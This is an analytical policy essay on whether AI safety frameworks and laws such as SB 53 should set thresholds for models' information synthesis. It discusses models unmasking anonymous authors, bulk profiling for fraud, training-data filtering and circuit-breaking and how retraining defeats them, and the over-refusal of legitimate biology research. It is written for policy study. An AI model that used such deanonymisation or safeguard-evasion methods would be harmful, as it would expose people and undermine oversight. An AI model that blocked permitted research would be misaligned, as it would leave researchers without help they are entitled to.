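Newer models can sometimes identify people without searching the web. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Most of the texts were anonymous peer reviews (15,136 of them) from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviewers' identities had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

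The same model gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. Desai and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so their results don't measure how much a model adds to what human investigators or search engines can already do.

Much of this ability is closer to recognising familiar writing than to combining sources. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by people who hadn't posted there. Its training data probably included much of the active users' writing.

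But the models' explanations often list several clues that are revealing only in combination. For one review in a Nature journal, Fable 5.2 cited the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist view on whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Few people fit all three descriptions, though many fit each one. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this evidence is only suggestive.

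A small test on 34 research papers gives better evidence that the models use more than the topic. Given only five keywords and asked to name two researchers in the area, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors for 12% of the papers. Given the full text and asked to name the author, it succeeded for 76%.

The models' stated confidence is also a fairly good guide to whether their answers are right. When Fable 5.2 gave its confidence as 25% or more, its answer was correct 87% of the time. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, novices who used models and felt completely certain were right less than half the time. An attacker can often check a name against other things that person has written, but a novice with a flawed laboratory plan may not find the mistake until the work fails.

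### A serious harm that falls below most thresholds

In several ways, identifying people fits a dangerous-capability threshold better than biology does. Few steps separate the model's answer from the harm. Researchers can measure the ability safely, using volunteers or people whose identities are already public. The harm is also hard to undo. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them.

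Exposing one person's information is not severe enough to meet the thresholds in most frameworks, which are reserved for mass casualties or enormous financial losses, even if that person is badly harmed. It is also doubtful that a model adds much risk when the target is a single person, since a patient stalker can read someone's old posts without one. The harm might be severe enough, and the added risk clearer, if a model allowed one person or organisation to expose a million people.

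#### The case that scale matters

Trying to identify a million people at $1 to $4 each would cost $1 million to $4 million. If a human investigator needed three hours per person, the same project would take three million hours, or about 1,500 people working full-time for a year. A rich government could pay for that, but it would have to recruit and supervise the investigators, and one of them might tell a journalist. With a model, the government could do without nearly all of them.

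The harm may also exceed the sum of the individual exposures. Lermen and colleagues worry that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists, and that people who fear identification will stop speaking freely. That fear may silence even people who are never identified. A count of deaths or financial losses would miss most of this harm.

Criminals could also use cheap profiles. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents used public information about people to write them personalised fraudulent emails. The agents built comprehensive profiles for 88% of their targets, and people clicked on the links in their emails about as often as in emails written by human experts. Since the agents performed about as well as skilled humans, their main advantage was again that they could do the work cheaply for many people.

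#### The case that it doesn't

Individual harms rarely add up to the level that frameworks are meant to address. If each victim of such a fraud lost $1,000 on average, 200 million people would have to fall for it before the losses reached $200 billion. If developers counted the total of many small harms towards a threshold, they might also have to include spam and bad financial advice, and the threshold would no longer be limited to unusual dangers. Profiling a population is somewhat different, because one government could do it deliberately as a single project. But assessing it would still require a measure of severity that most frameworks don't have.

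There is also little evidence for success on that scale. In the LinkedIn experiment, with 90% of answers right, the share of people found fell from 68% with 1,000 candidate accounts to 55% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extend this trend to estimate that the share would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. These estimates assume that everyone the attacker is looking for has an account among the candidates.

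In reality, many people won't have a matching account, which makes false matches a much bigger problem. In a separate experiment on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 has a matching account, models could still find at least 9% of those who do, with 90% of answers right. Out of a million targets, 100 would have a match, and the system would find nine of them. To keep 90% of its answers right, it could make only one mistake among the other 999,900 people. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on a sample of that size, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.06%, which would mean about 600 false matches alongside the nine correct ones.

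A high error rate would make the system nearly useless to a careful attacker. But a government that didn't mind punishing the wrong people might use it anyway, so the errors can add to the harm.

Some people are also more exposed than others. Fable 5.2 named only 26% of the 860 Reddit users in its test at least once, and people who never post give it no posts to analyse. Governments can often demand records from phone companies and websites within their borders, so a model may add little to what they can already learn about their own citizens. It probably helps private harassers more, as well as governments looking for critics who live abroad.

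Scale therefore strengthens the case for safeguards, but a threshold for it should specify how many people someone could identify, how reliably and at what cost. A general test of combining documents wouldn't measure any of these.

#### Safeguards against bulk use

It is not obvious which safeguards would work. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block this kind of attack, because it consists of steps such as summarising and ranking that look harmless on their own. Refusals offer little protection at present. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, even the two models that refused most often did so for less than 2% of the texts.

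Attempts to identify many people are easier to notice than attempts to identify one. A stalker asking about one person may look like any other curious user, but someone trying to identify a million people has to make at least a million requests. A developer could look for that many requests across accounts, although an attacker could spread them among several companies' models.

Nobody can monitor a model that an attacker runs on their own computers. Desai and colleagues tested only one openly available model on naming human authors, and it named the right reviewer for just 5% of the conference reviews. That is somewhat reassuring, but a system that searches for clues depends less on what the model remembers, so a weaker model might do much better with search than this figure suggests.

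## The objection that synthesis is what AI products sell

AI companies sell the ability to summarise documents and rank search results, which can also help someone unmask an anonymous account. The commercial objection to a threshold for information synthesis is that combining information is one of the main uses of AI models, so nearly every capable model would cross the threshold. On this argument, safeguards broad enough to limit the ability would spoil ordinary use, and developers would therefore ignore the threshold, weaken it until it had no effect, or lose their customers.

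### How often people ask models to combine information

Ceron and colleagues used automatic classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million messages sent to chatbots, from four collections made between 2023 and 2025. On average, 40% of the messages sought information. Information seeking was the largest category in three collections, with shares from 42% to 74%. In the fourth, most people wanted the chatbot to write or rework a text. The 74% comes from by far the smallest collection, about 6,500 messages donated by survey participants, who may not have chosen typical ones.

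Seeking information is a much wider category than synthesis. Only about 60% of the information-seeking questions were analytical, meaning they needed more than retrieval. If that share is typical, analytical questions made up about 24% of all messages (0.4 × 0.6). Not all of those need synthesis, but the 24% also leaves out writing tasks that do, such as turning several reports into a briefing. The share of messages that need synthesis could therefore be higher or lower than 24%, and it has probably changed since people got agents that search the web.

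Synthesis may also matter more to the companies than its share of messages suggests. OpenAI's and Google's deep-research products do little besides synthesis. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* advertises the company's models as the most advanced for coding and "knowledge work", and Tech.co's *Anthropic Targets Life Sciences Sector with New Claude Tool* lists literature reviews among the things Anthropic offers scientists. The claim that AI companies sell synthesis is therefore sound, although nobody has measured it as directly as the 40% figure suggests.

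### A costly threshold and an uninformative one

Whether nearly every capable model would cross the threshold depends on where a developer sets it. Several models can already combine two plainly stated facts without a mistake, so they would all cross a low threshold. Perhaps only the best deep-research agents would cross a high threshold this year, but most of their competitors might cross it next year.

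A threshold that catches many models could be a problem because it might cost too much, or because it might not help developers identify dangerous models. An expensive threshold can be worthwhile if it catches only dangerous models, but one that routinely catches harmless models is useless even if it is free.

Suppose there are 20 leading models and three of them could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If 18 models cross the synthesis threshold, including those three, a developer who learns that its model has crossed should raise the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 3 in 20 (15%) to 3 in 18 (about 17%). The developer has learned almost nothing, whatever the safeguards cost. If only five models cross, including the dangerous three, the chance rises to 60%, which is very useful to know.

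These numbers are invented, but they show that a threshold isn't flawed just because it catches nearly every model. If all 18 models were dangerous, the threshold should catch all 18, and the money spent on safeguards would go towards dealing with a real danger. The objection holds only if most of the models the threshold would catch are harmless. That may well be true if the threshold relies on a general test on harmless subjects, but lost sales are not evidence for it.

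### What safeguards have cost biologists

No developer appears to have tried to limit synthesis itself, so the best evidence on the drawbacks of broad safeguards comes from biology. In 2025 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan described the company's new safeguards as an attempt to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later the company launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader safeguards, which redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers.

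Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this frustration, but waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. In August, Anthropic released an update that, in its own tests, cut biology-related requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now get help with tasks such as interpreting lab results. But the model still didn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic accepted that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their work. That same month, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* promoted results that the company had obtained partly with a model most scientists weren't allowed to use.

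The 85% figure is hard to interpret because it counts all the diverted requests, whether or not Anthropic was right to divert them. It doesn't show how many of the remaining 15% were harmless.

Biologists have complained about other models too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes the bioengineer Patrick Boyle on using leading models in May 2026: "my daily experience is one of frustration". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. These statements establish that safeguards hinder some legitimate research, but not how much.

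Boyle also helped develop a better way to measure how much usefulness a model loses by refusing requests. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that look like real research but conceal a danger. A model can't do well on both kinds by refusing everything or by refusing nothing.

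Marshall and eight co-authors (2026) observe that some models freely provide high-risk information while others refuse to help with harmless science. They blame both failures on a lack of targeting, and sort biological content into three risk sets so that developers can target the most dangerous material. If they are right, withholding some of the help biologists have lost did not improve safety, and better classifiers could restore that help.

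A safeguard against synthesis in general would probably block far more harmless questions than one limited to biology. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer applies an equally accurate classifier to ten million questions across all subjects, and only the same 100 are dangerous, it still stops 95 of them but blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. The commercial objection is therefore right about broad safeguards, unless other subjects contain many more dangerous questions than this example assumes.

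### Five research projects that were hard to judge

Even within biology, a dangerous project can look much like a useful one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes five projects in which researchers used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. The company withheld the names of the researchers and institutions, and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

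| Project | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a virus spreads and escapes the immune system | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Studying how an animal virus adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Studying how a family of viruses disables immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let the work through |
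| Cataloguing and redesigning animal toxins | Helped to build the catalogue and the design software | Largely let the work through |
| Redesigning other toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Largely let the work through |

Every project had a plausible medical or scientific use. In the third project, the applicant wanted to weaken a virus by removing a gene, and Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. The classifiers let the two toxin projects through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these projects involved trained scientists working on new molecules.

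Researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Asking most of them about their intentions would not have revealed that they were working on weapons.

Much of what made Anthropic suspicious had little to do with the content of the questions. For example, one project was to take place at a military institute, and one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the accounts because the users were in regions it doesn't serve. The company concludes that a classifier cannot both enable the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical subjects like these, and that the only safe way to offer such abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

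The cases illustrate the difficulty well but are poor evidence of how common it is. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and outsiders can't check them, as a sceptic on X complained in a post quoted by The National (2026). The report also describes a less selective search, which covered 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

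Measuring synthesis would not have helped to identify the worrying projects. An application for funding to cure a disease has to combine about as many sources as one for something sinister. The worrying projects differed from the rest, if at all, in their subject and the people behind them.

Vetting people has its own drawbacks. The researcher studying the animal virus worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, so a respectable affiliation is not enough to show that someone should have access. Programmes that rely on affiliations also favour people who have them. OpenAI's special access programme, for instance, is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user argues that the restrictions add another barrier for scientists in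 Brazil and other countries where laboratories have fewer resources. This is one person's account, but a small laboratory could plausibly struggle to qualify.

### Restricting subjects and users

Safeguards need not limit the ability that a threshold measures, and developers already restrict answers about biology while selling synthesis to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations working on cybersecurity or the life sciences.

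On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A 0.7-point loss is strong evidence against the claim that safeguards must ruin a model for ordinary use. But an average can hide a large loss for a few people, such as a virologist who finds the model useless for her work, even if a physicist may lose nothing.

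In biology, OpenAI has even restricted access to a product that offers synthesis. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists "literature synthesis" among the model's features, and only approved users can use the model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported at the launch in April 2026 that customers would need to be doing legitimate research and have strong security controls. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier in which vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biology after detailing their plans.

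These examples answer the commercial objection, but they weaken the case for a separate synthesis threshold. If the safeguards apply only to biology, a biology threshold can trigger them, and a general score for combining documents adds little. The examples better support testing synthesis as one component of a biology threshold. They are also less useful for personal information, where a harmful request may consist of ordinary steps not tied to any one subject.

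### Removing dangerous documents from the training data

A developer could instead try to keep the model ignorant of the dangerous subject and leave its general skills alone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

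The researchers measured the models' knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%. The researchers therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they had the models judge each answer without seeing the others.

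On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The models also gained little of the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models each question together with the relevant abstract. The filtered models now did well, much like the unfiltered ones. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it, so it offers little protection once a model can search for documents that contain the knowledge.

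However, this was a test of retrieval. Each abstract contained the answer, and the questions were supposed to be trivial for anyone who had read it. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask the models to combine several papers to reach a conclusion that none of the papers stated. A filtered model might be worse at that, because it would lack the background to judge which papers mattered. But Detkov and colleagues found that much more capable models could combine facts about invented people and things, so missing background may not be much of an obstacle.

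O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that if an attacker can connect a model to a search tool, the model probably adds little, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This holds if the attacker needs only one page, but not if the hard part is combining many pages, which the search tool won't do. How well filtering protects anyone therefore depends on whether synthesis is the obstacle, as does the case for a threshold.

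Circuit-breaking, another safeguard, can partly fill the gap. It trains a model so that dangerous material scrambles its internal processing, and models trained this way resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But no combination of defences held up when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text, which is a serious weakness for models whose weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from the models' ability to use supplied text by storing the removed documents in a database open only to trusted users.

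O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered out too much rather than too little, so they probably removed some material useful to biologists. They also used small models and tested them only with multiple-choice questions, so filtering might work differently on a leading model.

The results suggest that evaluators should test for synthesis in biology and give the models documents to work from. A test on harmless subjects would probably give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same score, even though the unfiltered model has learned far more about dangerous biology. A biology test without documents would make the filtered model look safer than it is when connected to a search engine.

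### Whether developers would keep to it

The prediction that developers would ignore a costly threshold has not held up well in biology. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. It later blocked biology questions in Fable 5, although one of its staff had told reporters that the company wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life-science work to run on Claude. Anthropic was still releasing new models with restrictions on biology in the autumn, so the safeguards evidently had not put it out of business.

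Dilution is more plausible. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's safeguards within months of the launch, and when it announced Fable 5.1, it said customers had complained about safeguards, price and data retention. The change may have been an improvement, since Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful questions. But customers would welcome a more accurate classifier and a more lenient one equally, so we can't tell from their approval which one they got.

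Competition adds to the pressure, and some developers' policies let them relax safeguards that rivals don't match. In one of the five cases in Anthropic's threat report, requests that Claude would have refused went to a competitor's more permissive model. A safeguard on synthesis in general would affect far more customers than one on biology, so developers would be more tempted to weaken it.

Developers have a stake in this question because they sell synthesis, and they supply most of the figures on what safeguards cost and how well they work. LatchBio, which publicised the complaints about refusals, is a bioinformatics company with its own interest in less restricted models. These interests don't refute the commercial objection, whose strength doesn't depend on who makes it. They also differ between companies, since one that has already paid for a vetting programme might welcome a rule that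 forced its rivals to build one. But they are a reason to check the figures independently. Independent evaluators could run tests like the one by Wintermute and colleagues on every major release, and publish how often each model refuses routine work and how often it helps with disguised dangerous requests.

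## Where frameworks and laws draw the line

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions information synthesis in its current weapons thresholds. Those thresholds may already cover it, depending on how one reads a few phrases. The same problem is more acute in a California law.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier has little advantage over public information or search engines, or gives only minor help, such as one that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains". A model in the middle tier gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The example is accurate, detailed information, much like a conversation with an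 expert, that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. A model in the top tier helps experts develop new threats or can complete the whole process without people.

The examples for the lower two tiers don't include combining information across domains, as Swanson did when he connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome. One could argue that the words "within distinct domains" imply that a model leaves the lowest tier once it crosses from one domain to another, but also that OpenAI would have listed such an ability in the middle tier if it mattered.

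Neither argument is strong, because the examples only illustrate the tiers. The middle tier depends on whether novices get meaningful help, which synthesis could provide. A conclusion that no source states is also, almost by definition, hard to get from the open internet. The middle tier therefore probably covers synthesis that is useful enough to a novice. However, evaluators who design their tests around the examples may never test for synthesis.

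The tiers also overlap because they use different baselines. OpenAI compares models in the lowest tier with search engines, without giving a date, and models in the middle tier with the tools of 2021. A model could fit both tiers if it were little better than today's search engines, which include AI-written answers, but far better than the tools of 2021. OpenAI would probably choose the higher tier, because its practice is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out.

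Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, covers models that could give a well-resourced team the scarce expertise it would otherwise need from one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

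According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those models could already combine some information, so a new model's synthesis counts for less against this baseline than against OpenAI's. The wording of CB-1 includes no baseline, so Anthropic can choose one for each test.

| Threshold or rule | Who gets the help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lowest CBRN tier | Anyone | Public information or search engines, no date |
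| OpenAI, middle CBRN tier | Novices | The tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| California's exclusion for public information | Anyone | Sources other than AI models, no date |

Synthesis matters more to CB-1 than to CB-2. A model that combined the published literature might save a team of scientists months of reading, but a leading specialist also knows things that nobody has published. The current wording of CB-2, which is about replacing such a specialist, makes this difference clearer. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic previously described the threshold as assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Anthropic calls its May 2026 revision a clarification, but replacing a specialist sounds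 harder than assisting a team, so the revision may have raised the threshold.

Assessments of whether a model has crossed CB-1 can also rely on evidence that isn't about novices. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, describes Claude Mythos Preview as likely to have crossed the threshold and mentions, among other things, that the model's information saves even experts substantial time. This is good evidence that the model is useful, but it doesn't show what people with an undergraduate degree could do with it.

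OpenAI's wording may change soon, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version still seemed to be in force in late October, when Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) used it to explain how the company had classified a new model.

### When competitors have weaker safeguards

A frozen baseline keeps a model above a threshold, but the safeguards attached to that threshold can still change. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

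The requirement to remain more protective than the other developer is weak if that developer has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter in principle, but a company could satisfy it by arguing that attackers will use the other model anyway. That argument would be especially tempting for information synthesis, because many companies sell research agents. OpenAI's model would still be above the threshold, but OpenAI would have to do less to safeguard it.

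Anthropic also makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. It aims to follow its recommendations for the whole industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, but says it can't promise to follow them alone. It worries that if careful developers stopped development to add protections and others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

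### California's exclusion for public information

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers choose their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk", but they must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they define and assess those thresholds.

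AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The statute requires both the scale of harm and the conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents them as alternatives.

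The law excludes some risks, such as those from information in a model's answer that the public can also get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots.

This exclusion works like a baseline with no date, so a page published next year will count. A chatbot's answer doesn't count, and an AI-written summary at the top of a search page probably doesn't either. But if someone copies a chatbot's answer onto a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, which could exempt the same answer when a model gives it again. OpenAI's baseline avoids this problem because it is fixed at 2021, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold with information that California's law excludes.

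### Forty papers and one plan

Suppose the facts needed for an attack are spread over forty published papers, and a model combines only those facts into a plan that none of the papers contains.

On a broad reading of the exclusion, the risk from this plan doesn't count, because the "information" is the public facts in the forty papers and the model has only rearranged them. The statute refers to "a source", but lawyers often read a singular noun as including the plural. The exclusion's history gives this reading some support. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative staff analysis, lists the exclusion among changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Opponents who wanted a narrower law would presumably have preferred a broader exclusion.

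On a narrow reading, the information that the model outputs is the plan itself, so forty papers in different journals are not a "substantially similar form" of it. The same staff analysis offers some support for this reading. In explaining the biological risk, it describes how models have sped up research by "synthesizing expertise from different fields" and presenting it accessibly. If synthesis is the source of the danger, it would be odd for the law to exclude a plan because the information in it was already public.

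The narrow reading seems better, mainly because the broad one makes the words about form nearly redundant. Almost any dangerous answer can be broken into facts that are each public. If that were enough, the exclusion could cover most of the risk from expert-level help, which the definition explicitly includes. But the staff analysis is only weak evidence of what legislators meant, and no court appears to have interpreted the clause.

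Whether the exclusion applies also depends on what the model did with the papers. If it only listed their findings with references, the exclusion probably applies, because the findings are already public in a similar form. A plan that puts those findings in order without adding anything is a borderline case. If the model also worked out why two papers disagreed and inferred a step that none of the papers described, that step isn't public in any form, and even a supporter of the broad reading would struggle to exclude it.

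During a conversation, a model might also answer someone's follow-up questions and find mistakes in their work. Such help depends on what that person has already done, so it is unlikely to exist elsewhere in a similar form. Even if the model's first answer resembled a textbook, a developer couldn't safely assume that the exclusion covered the whole conversation.

The choice of reading could affect both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Developers must report harm resulting from a catastrophic risk within 15 days of discovering it, and the report goes to the state. If the risk from the plan doesn't count as catastrophic, a developer might not have to report an attack that used it. The law also protects certain employees who report a substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Someone who warned that a model was good at turning public papers into attack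 plans might have less protection under the broad reading, although other laws could still protect them.

Developers can go further than the law requires. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its main policy and deals with California's definition separately. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53, and the framework's definition of systemic risk uses the law's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion without repeating the law's exclusion. The framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI describes CBRN risk as including significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. That description fits synthesis well, since having to combine scattered sources is one such barrier.

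As it stood before the governor acted on it, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Its article doesn't mention an exclusion for public information, but it doesn't mention California's either, so the omission is weak evidence that New York's bill lacked one. The bill did require a developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. A developer could argue that its model was not a substantial factor if the attacker could easily have found the same plan elsewhere. That argument would be much weaker if the attacker could have found only the forty papers.

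### OpenAI's five criteria

The laws leave it to developers to decide which capabilities deserve thresholds. OpenAI has the clearest published test, which it based partly on a framework by Meta. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives a capability its own tracked category, with thresholds and safeguards, if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The table applies these criteria to synthesis in general, synthesis in biology, and the bulk identification of people from scattered clues.

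| Criterion | Synthesis in general | Synthesis in biology | Identifying people in bulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Only through a particular domain | Yes | Yes, but for a lesser harm |
| Measurable | Tests exist, but don't track severe harm | Partly | Yes |
| Severe | Only through a particular domain | Yes | Probably not |
| Net new | Yes, for speed and cost | Likely for planning, unproven for whole attacks | Probably, for scale and cost |
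| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on the domain | Yes | Partly |

Synthesis in general can lead to severe harm only through something more specific, such as biology. If such an indirect link were enough to make a risk plausible, reading comprehension would also qualify, because an attacker's model has to understand text. Synthesis in general likewise meets the severity and irremediability criteria only because of the harms possible in a narrower subject.

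Measuring synthesis is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI requires tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for severe harm. Benchmarks for deep-research agents measure how well reports cover a subject, but nobody has shown that a high score predicts success in helping an attacker. Evaluators could come closer to meeting the requirement in biology, where OpenAI already tests whether models can acquire sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon. A test of whether a model can fit those stages together would add to the existing ones.

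OpenAI's net new criterion is more favourable to a synthesis threshold than it first appears. An outcome fails the criterion only if people could already achieve it with older tools "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Experts have always combined papers, but if a model let novices do the same, or let one person do it a million times, the outcome would still be new in OpenAI's sense.

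It is difficult to choose which outcome to judge models by. Trials with novices suggest that recent models have achieved something new in helping people write better plans, but the evidence that they would help a novice complete an attack is much weaker, because the models of mid-2025 gave no significant overall benefit in the laboratory. The completed attack is the more relevant outcome because OpenAI's criteria concern severe harm.

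Bulk identification is measurable, hard to undo, and new in its scale and cost, but it probably isn't severe enough to meet OpenAI's standard.

California's lower bar makes only a limited difference. If a fraudster used profiles to steal $1,000 from each of slightly more than a million people, the losses would exceed $1 billion. But they would count only if they arose from a single incident and the model had committed the theft without meaningful human oversight. Exposing a million people's names would not count by itself.

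OpenAI's framework also has a list of research categories for capabilities that fail the criteria, including abilities that might undermine safeguards the company relies on elsewhere. Synthesis is a reasonable candidate. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering biology documents out of a model's training data did not stop it from using such documents when it was given them. The better a model is at combining documents it finds online, the less protection filtering offers. Listing synthesis would commit OpenAI to developing threat models and better tests, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible, but would not restrict anyone's use of the model.

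### The precedent of persuasion

OpenAI used to track another general ability, persuasion, but dropped it in April 2025 when it adopted the five criteria. It said that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions, but it didn't say which criterion they failed. OpenAI continued to restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations, but outside the framework.

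Like synthesis, persuasion has everyday harmless uses and can contribute to many different harms. OpenAI's handling of persuasion suggests that the company would reject a separate threshold for synthesis and deal with the problem through rules on use.

thezvi disputes the decision in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He points to the company's original Critical threshold, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model would be far more persuasive than ordinary advertising and could plausibly do severe harm. A similar argument applies to synthesis. Today's models may be safe enough at combining documents, but a model that could draw every important conclusion implied by the scientific literature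 could be dangerous.

The argument is a good reason to keep watching a general ability, but it doesn't give a way to measure when the ability becomes dangerous. OpenAI ran into this problem again in its Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but doesn't set tiers for it, though it does for CBRN and cybersecurity. OpenAI presumably lists manipulation to comply with the European code, since California's definition doesn't include it. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand for many of these risks.

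More recently, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggest using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to help set these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is an even more general ability than synthesis.

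This weakens the idea that a threshold must concern a particular domain. But the proposal is about people losing control of systems far more capable than themselves, and general ability is much more closely related to that danger than to a particular weapon. The first threshold would also focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which has little to do with the misuse of public documents.

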